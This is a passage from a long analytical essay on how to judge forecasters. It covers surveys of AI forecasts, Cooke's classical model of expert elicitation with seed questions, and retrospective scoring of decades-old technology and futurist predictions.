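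Cotra's own review shows that a high rank can conceal large errors when other forecasters make them too. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and missing badly on revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. The median respondent had forecast $16 billion, so that miss barely affected the ranking.

### Whether the 2026 round allows a second look at the same people

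One year's leaderboard can't show whether the ranking lasts. The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, and AI Futures Project invited the previous year's entrants to return before entries closed on 25 January. All the questions were optional, and the announcement describes no way of matching anonymous entrants between the two years. People who enter both times under their own names or publish their forecasts can be compared. The second round is therefore useful for following a handful of well-known people, who are also the most likely to have done well the first time. A proper test would match all the entrants, including those who finished in the middle.

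Cotra's record is the easiest to follow. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's median forecast for the longest AI "time horizon" at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That forecast looks good, since METR, which measures time horizons, reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Cotra was also about 80% confident that AI would not yet be able to write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. But in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been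 drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Even good forecasters get some things wrong, and two forecasts from one person show little about skill. Still, this miss, like most of the others in this section, happened because AI advanced faster than informed people expected.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best prospect for a real comparison is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying monthly in 2025. The panel's purpose is to find out what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the second survey, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

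Few of the panel's questions have resolved, so its members' forecasts are easier to compare than their accuracy. Across the first three waves, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts usually expected more progress, as they had in 2022. Forecasts varied little between types of expert. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. If detailed technical knowledge drove these forecasts, computer scientists and economists should have disagreed more often.

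In late 2025 the panel forecast the best scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* points out that the best score in 2026 will therefore be at least what experts had expected for 2030. The miss is smaller than it sounds because, according to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

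Another question, from spring 2026, was what the longest time horizon of any model would be by the end of the year, measured at 80% success, a stricter standard than the 50% in Cotra's forecast. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The medians implied a doubling about every seven months, while METR's November report puts the actual doubling time, for the 50% horizon, at about 3.6 months. All three groups made almost the same forecast, so the final figure can't show which of them is better.

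The second wave also asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The top quarter of experts said 81% or more, and the bottom quarter said 30% or less. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. An expert who had said 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who had said 30% gets 0.49. As in the 2022 tournament, experts who were more optimistic about AI scored better, but a single outcome can't show whether they understood more or were simply more hopeful.

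Superforecasters may not be neutral judges of every technology. In early 2026, for example, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters themselves on ForecastBench, and Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to describing their answers as "bullish". De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July the institute was announcing that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans. The panel's forecasts remain open because parity falls short of beating superforecasters.

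The panel's superforecasters have moved closer to its experts on AI. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panel members rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. On a related question, the median superforecaster now expects an AI system to manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. People who are good at revising their views would be expected to shift like this. The shift also means that superforecasters' AI forecasts from 2022 are a poor guide to how well they will do on questions they answer today.

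In a small pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of their disagreement about a speedup therefore seems to be about what AI will soon be able to do. The groups stayed far apart on extreme consequences for society, such as a sudden doubling of world energy use. The experts' medians were above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. None of these forecasts has resolved, and with so few participants, a couple of people could shift the medians.

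### Three explanations for the same results

General forecasting skill may carry over to technology questions by itself, or only when the forecaster also knows the field. Alternatively, the comparisons may mostly reflect one shared surprise, the speed of AI progress, which favored people who were already optimistic about it.

The 2022 tournament is some evidence that general forecasting skill carries over to technology without specialist knowledge. If forecasting technology required years in the field, superforecasters should have finished well behind the experts, but they didn't. This rules out a large handicap for generalists on questions about the next few years, provided they can read the experts' arguments, as they could in the tournament. It is weaker evidence about generalists working alone. The tournament can't show whether people who forecast politics better also forecast technology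 better, because every superforecaster had already met the same high standard. Tetlock's older study can't show this either, because all its questions were about politics and economics.

The AI outcomes in the tournament and the high ranks of AI forecasters in the AI Digest survey support the idea that skill needs domain knowledge. The climate outcomes are evidence against a simple version of that idea, because climate experts did worse than the superforecasters. So is the similarity between computer scientists' and economists' forecasts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, though a shared opinion can still be well informed. The AI Digest survey shows that people with experience in AI can forecast benchmark scores reasonably well a year ahead, but it had no comparison group of generalists, so it doesn't show whether an outsider with the same charts would have done as well.

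Nearly all these studies lack a group of specialists who are also proven forecasters. They include people with forecasting skill and no specialist knowledge, people with specialist knowledge and unknown forecasting skill, and people with neither. If domain knowledge multiplies skill, the missing group should stand out. Cotra and Wildeford may belong to it, but two people are too few for a comparison. An organization could look for others among its own specialists by asking them seed questions, whose answers it already knows.

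A shared surprise is the explanation that best fits the numbers. The ratio between two forecasters' probabilities for an event that happened measures how strongly the event favours one over the other. On the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, the ratios favoured the experts by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. If those outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same advance in language models drove all four. If they count as one event, the ratio is about 3 to 1, which could easily be luck.

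That reading also explains the climate results, where progress fell short of expectations and the more cautious group was more accurate. It can't be the full explanation, because people who were optimistic about AI had reasons, and some of the experts' reasons may have been good. The test is whether the same people are still more accurate when the next surprise goes in the opposite direction.

None of the results so far includes such a test, but the data to run it are accumulating. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks the same few hundred people new questions, and its organizers plan to continue until 2028. If they score individuals, and include technologies that are likely to disappoint as well as ones that are advancing quickly, they could see whether a person's accuracy on AI in one year predicts their accuracy on AI the next, and whether it predicts their accuracy on anything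 else. Until then, an employer can treat a strong general record as some evidence of technical foresight, roughly equal to a specialist's credentials, but should give little weight to a string of correct AI forecasts that all depended on fast progress.

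## Expert elicitation and the use of test questions to weight experts

Risk analysts have spent decades working out which specialists to trust. They use expert elicitation, the practice of collecting probabilities from specialists about quantities that are hard to measure, such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the practice to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how widely its experts disagreed. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against real data before using their judgements, a procedure known as the classical model.

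### How the classical model scores an expert

Experts answer target questions, whose answers the organizer needs, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they usually state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If their probabilities are right, 5% of the true values will fall below the 5% quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95% quantile.

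The organizer counts how often the truth fell in each interval and tests whether luck could explain the departure from that 5/45/45/5 split. If N is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of truths in interval k and pₖ the expected share, the test statistic is:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the p-value of this test, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The organizer reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

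With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose an expert's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges. Each observed share is 0.25, and T = 40 × (0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45)) = 20.4. The p-value is about 0.0001. The table compares this expert with others who answered the same 20 questions.

| Truths in each interval | Truths outside the 90% range | T | Calibration score |
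|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Experts lose little on this score by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model multiplies it by an information score that is higher for narrow ranges. The information score compares an expert's probabilities with an even spread over the whole plausible range. For one question it is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the plausible range that interval k covers. If that range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

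Calibration affects the product far more than information does, because information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. If the expert in the example doubled the width of every range, they would lose about half of their information score. But if their errors follow a bell curve, about 4 of the 20 true values would then fall outside the ranges instead of 10, and their calibration score would rise more than 4,000-fold. An overconfident expert can therefore fix a poor score by giving wider ranges, without learning anything new about the subject. This means the classical model mainly tests whether people know how uncertain they are.

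The organizer weights each expert's probabilities by the product of the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The organizer chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted combination its best score on the seed questions. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and only two of the experts received any weight. The expert with the narrowest ranges on the target questions had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion.

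### Most specialists are badly calibrated

Across 33 panels held between 2006 and 2015, there were 320 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

These figures exaggerate the problem when a panel's seed questions are related, because one shock can then affect many of them at once, as in a tournament. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates shifted with the assumptions. In an older set of 45 studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. That share would be 53% if each study's questions carried half the information their number suggests. Poor calibration is therefore common even after a generous correction,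 but a score of 0.0001 on related questions is weaker evidence against a person than it looks. The same correction would raise the score in the worked example to 0.017.

### Whether seed questions predict performance on other questions

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the target questions. Organizers can seldom check this directly, because they usually can't observe the answers to the target questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) instead set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-based weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. *Expert forecasting with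 and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 panels, and the performance-based weights did better in 42.

Those wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions in the larger set, the weighted combinations were more informative than the equal-weight ones but had a lower average calibration score (0.43 against 0.54). Whether that is a good trade depends on the measure, which here was the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to earlier comparisons, which also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Cross-validation tests the weights on questions that weren't used to set them, but it still scores the results with the same measure.

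The case for weighting is weaker on other measures. Calleo simulated panels and scored them on new questions with a proper scoring rule for quantiles. Weighting without a cutoff beat equal weights by 13 to 19%, but the usual optimized cutoff gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates with the truth on the seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times those of the weighted combination's median and 1.46 times those of the equal-weight combination's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them instead of averaging medians. Weighting cut the error by only about a tenth compared with equal weights, and that was on the same questions used to set the weights.

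An employer needs to know whether the same individuals would come out on top again. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the questions chosen. Panels like this one can't reliably identify a single best expert.

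Test questions can show that experts differ by more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, repeating this 1,000 times per panel, to see what scores would look like if no expert were consistently better or worse than the others. In 20 of 49 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than 95% of the shuffled averages. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. They estimate that in about a fifth of the panels, the differences between experts may have been noise.

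Someone who consistently gives ranges that are too narrow would produce this pattern, and so would someone who leans the same way on a set of related questions. The shuffling test therefore shows that people behave consistently within one session, but not that they have better knowledge of the future. Cooke, who invented the method, is also an author of the most favourable studies. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights perform on held-out questions, found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that Clemen's approach of removing one question at a time is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting the answer to that question.

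### Status as a substitute for testing

Seed questions would be unnecessary if specialists already knew which colleagues to trust. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether they do, with 123 people working in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants briefly described their careers and then rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's topic. They answered five to ten factual questions privately, discussed the answers and answered again.

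The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even where most had just met. The ratings also correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84). But none of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. These ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it.

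Status may still be a weak guide to knowledge, roughly as informative as the typical psychological measure in the forecasting tournaments. With around 20 people in a workshop, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would have been significant. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in both rounds, with higher-rated people doing better. The questions tested knowledge of existing facts, so the link to foresight could be weaker still. Colson and Cooke report that weights based on scientific citations have also performed poorly, in some cases producing combined judgements with unacceptable calibration.

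### Elicited energy costs against simple models

Energy technology offers a rare chance to compare elicited forecasts with outcomes. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used models to generate the forecasts that would have been made in various past years for six technologies, then checked them against actual costs in 2019. Each model followed either Moore's law or Wright's law. Under Moore's law, costs fall at a steady rate over time. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, so if that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost by about half.

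The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer. Nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated progress. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying because the experts' 2019 ranges had missed more often. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the climate research institute CMCC, underestimating progress may lead governments to overestimate the cost of cutting emissions.

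These results concern methods, so they can't show whether a few of the experts would have beaten the models. But they set a demanding baseline for anyone who claims to foresee costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* tested its cost-forecasting methods on the histories of more than 50 technologies. Experts also rely on recent trends. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes its results partly to the cost reductions of the previous five years. An expert who only continues a trend adds nothing to the model, so seed questions about costs should include some set just before a trend broke.

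### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for opinions without giving respondents test questions. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2047. In a similar 2022 survey, the median date was 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is newer and includes questions that resolve soon enough to score respondents' forecasts.

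A 13-year shift in the forecast within one year could be a sensible response to surprising progress, but the effect of wording is harder to defend. The 2026 review reports that different framings of the question produced substantially different answers, and it discusses a framing about "full automation". If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, people could in principle automate every job, so the forecast dates for reaching that capability and for full automation should be close. When an answer depends on the phrasing, it isn't clear which forecast to hold the respondent to. The review adds that AI experts necessarily lack a track record on artificial general intelligence, which makes their calibration difficult to judge.

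### Where seed questions about the future come from

The main objection to using the classical model for technology is that good seed questions have to resemble the target question, but when the target is a technology that doesn't exist yet, no similar question has a known answer. General-knowledge questions can't replace them. Colson and Cooke note that specialists do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these don't predict how they do in their own field. By contrast, Cooke and a colleague found that teachers at a technical training institution scored better than its students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

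Practitioners reply that suitable questions are easier to find than they seem. They can ask about the same quantity at an earlier date. In the Great Lakes study, the targets included fish catches and spending on sport fishing in 2025, and the seed questions were about the 2006 values, which government agencies hadn't yet published. Seed questions can also come from forthcoming reports, unpublished measurements and unusual breakdowns of existing data. In an elicitation on food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average of 48 experts' medians was 533.

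Cooke and colleagues add that organizers who struggle to write seed questions often haven't defined their targets. They recommend describing each target as an experiment that would be possible in principle, because this tends to bring to mind similar experiments that someone has run but not published. The organizing team needs a specialist to do this. In the ice sheet study, agreeing on the best seed questions took longer than generating them.

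These replies explain how to find seed questions, but they don't prove that the answers identify who is right about the distant future. None of the 33 panels from 2006 to 2015 had outcomes for its target questions, and only two of the 45 earlier ones did. The best available evidence is indirect. In Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-range questions moderately predicted calibration on long-range ones, so performance on a seed question about next year is probably somewhat informative about a target five years away. If there is no convincing link between seed and target questions, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) gives a reason to weight experts equally, which is that choosing weights adds its own uncertainty.

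Colson and Cooke also accept that expert judgement isn't suitable for every question. The field must have relevant expertise and related measurements, and there may be no predictive expertise where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. A question about battery costs in 2035 meets the first condition, because next year's costs can serve as a seed question. Asking when machines will outperform people at everything may fail that condition, and the answer may also depend heavily on human behaviour.

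## The record of technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Seed questions about next year give only indirect evidence about who can forecast a decade ahead. Forecasts made decades ago should give direct evidence, because their dates have passed. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, looked for such evidence and found that most of it was hard to use.

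### Why old forecasts teach so little

Vague wording was the most obvious problem. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another was that a central store of data with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled that forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasters were precise, including one who wrote in 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

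Even a precise forecast can't be checked without the right records. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two sources researchers found had no figures for exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies had no baseline to compare the forecasts with. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because most organizers had no plan to check the answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who wrote or paid for even the most famous long-range studies never went back to score their forecasts.

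The worst gap for judging individuals is that organizers seldom ask several competing forecasters the same questions. Open Philanthropy's own forecasts have some of the same problems. Its staff write them quickly as part of their grant write-ups, and many are too imprecise to judge later.

### Hit rates from 35% to 76%

Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic check, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. Analysts could verify 435 of them. They defined vague words in advance, taking "significant" to mean more than 15% and "soon" to mean within five years. They treated "probably" as a prediction that the event would happen and excluded forecasts worded only with "may" or "could".

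A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology, 41% for demographics and 18% for the economy.

Mullins estimated that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time if the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. But the margin grows with the length of the forecast, and so does the chance of a lucky hit. The table applies Mullins's formula to each length.

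| Length of forecast | Years that count as a success | Chance of success by luck | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 12% | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 8 to 13 | 13 to 22% | 33% |
| 21 to 36 years | 14 to 23 | 23 to 38% | 36% |

Mullins concluded that accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people looked. The table suggests that the generous margin for distant dates hid a decline in accuracy, and that forecasts made more than 20 years ahead may have been little better than guessing. However, the guessing model is crude, and Muehlhauser didn't find it convincing.

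The comparison of methods has a similar weakness. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded in 38 of 80 cases (48%), and forecasts based on expert opinion in 10 of 61 (16%). The experts' rate was below the 21% benchmark for guessing, although Mullins reports that every method beat guessing. The statistical test showed only that the experts weren't significantly worse than guessing. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, while half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population. City populations are probably easier to predict than inventions, so the gap may be due more to the subjects being forecast than to the experts' ability.

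That RAND report also shows how awkward grading could be. It predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. The analysts suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

An earlier study by the same firm, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), covered about 300 forecasts. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the claim about experts, since the predicted event eventually happened for about a third of the expert forecasts and two thirds of the trend forecasts.

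In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling one), and counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with at most about half in other fields.

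Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. Kahn and Wiener also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so their confidence in the main list should have been higher than that. If they had put 90% on each of the 100 forecasts and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45. Putting 50% on every forecast would have scored better, at 0.25.

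Kott and Perconti (2018) report the highest accuracy, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. Expert assessors gave forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 an average score of 0.76 for accuracy.

| Study | Forecasts | Judging method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents on many subjects | Analysts checked whether the event came near the predicted date | 35% succeeded |
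| Albright | 100 innovations, from one book | Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5 | About 45% accurate |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology for 2020 | Experts rated the accuracy of each statement | Average accuracy 0.76 |

These figures can't show that military forecasters were twice as good as the others, because the forecasts differed in difficulty and an average rating can give credit for a near miss that Mullins's rule would count as wrong. The differences between fields are more informative because each comes from one study using one rule. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and Albright found the same for computing. Kott and Perconti also found a large gap between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects. A person's hit rate therefore depends partly on their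 field.

### Two verdicts on famous futurists

Studies of named people seem closer to the question of individual foresight, but two of them reached opposite conclusions in 2022. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Dan Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and found no good record among them. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he reports on the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research graded hundreds of predictions from their non-fiction, and between 32% and 47% of those with a clear answer were right.

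Much of the disagreement comes from how predictions are graded. Luu graded them as written, so a prediction with the wrong date generally failed. Luu also graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge wrote in 2004. They scored 4.5 out of nine as written, and between seven and eight with credit for getting the general direction right, which futurists often give themselves.

Kurzweil's record shows how far the rule can move a result. An admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", which gives the widely repeated figure of 86%. Luu checked the list that the admirer cited and got 7%. In another study, volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 (true) to 5 (false). *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the number of true predictions under four rules:

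| Rule for calling a prediction true | True predictions out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median rating of 1 | 6 |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 |
| Most common rating of 1 | 14 |

All four rules give a low figure, so Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were poor if partial truth doesn't count. Karnofsky counted it and still found that false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. For Kurzweil's predictions about 2009, the two groups of ratings were about equal. Karnofsky called the whole record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

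Arb treated the science fiction writers more generously than Luu would have. Most of their predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. Karnofsky's percentages also leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, as does the first figure in each cell of the table. The second figure counts them as wrong.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
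|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% / 35% | 73% / 48% | 48% / 36% |
| Clarke | 47% / 40% | 51% / 43% | 58% / 50% |
| Heinlein | 32% / 28% | 41% / 35% | 6% / 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most, having written in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Clarke had a higher hit rate, overall and on difficult predictions, but Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less striking because many were predictions that progress would be unexciting. Which of the top two ranks first therefore depends on whether the reader gives more weight to hit rate or to how striking the successes were.

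Heinlein's poor result is more robust. On difficult predictions with a clear answer, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right and Asimov got 10 of 21. If the predictions were independent, luck would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 tries. But they weren't independent, because Heinlein made many bold claims about space travel, and one mistaken belief could make most of them wrong. The graders also already knew how each prediction had turned out when they had to guess how surprising it would have seemed decades earlier.

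Graders don't always agree, even when they use the same rubric. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in an Asimov newspaper article. The model and Arb's graders gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and the model generally graded more harshly.

Luu and Karnofsky also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and treats overconfidence as a separate fault. Luu asks whether readers should have believed the predictions. A futurist who presents surprising predictions as certain and gets 45% of them right passes Karnofsky's test but fails Luu's. If the futurists had stated probabilities, a proper scoring rule would have rewarded insight and penalized overconfidence in a single score.

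### How a reputation outgrows a record

Luu describes two habits that make futurists look more accurate than they are. Some make vague predictions and claim credit for anything similar that happens. Others make many predictions and mention only the successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions with a 4% hit rate can cite 20 successes.

A perfect record can also be misleading. The economist Bryan Caplan had won 23 of 23 public bets when Luu wrote. He mostly waits for someone to say something unrealistic and then bets against it. This takes good judgement, but it can't identify a big change until that change is already very likely. He also nearly lost one of the bets. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left a month after that date.

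Luu credits a few people with foresight, including Yegge and the Microsoft executives who wrote memos about the internet in the 1990s. Luu attributes their success to deep knowledge of their field and a habit of studying their own mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but Luu chose these people from memory because their predictions had seemed good, and the same kind of selection makes famous successes unreliable evidence. Luu replies that Yegge kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed them.

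Access to information also explains some of their success. Luu found the Microsoft memos eerily prescient until joining Google in 2013, where many trends that outsiders couldn't see were fairly obvious to employees. An insider's good predictions may therefore come from inside information rather than foresight.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, checked in 2022

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts included a few questions that avoided most of these problems. Everyone answered the same questions with probabilities, and the outcomes are now known for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The questions are about politics, but one of the two topics, the spread of nuclear weapons, depends partly on engineering.

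In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with evidence from a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast border changes and secessions in 40 cases. The researchers counted people as specialists if they said they had worked or published on the topic. The 1988 group included four nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group included 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. The rest were highly educated generalists.

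The table gives each group's average Brier score and its discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't. A discrimination of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators.

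| Topic and group | Brier score | Discrimination at 5 years | Discrimination at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists were more alarmed than the generalists, but they were wrong less often when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear (23% of the time, against 45%). Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat two baselines: a forecast of no change, and a forecast based on the actual rate at which countries went nuclear, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists had no advantage over generalists on borders.

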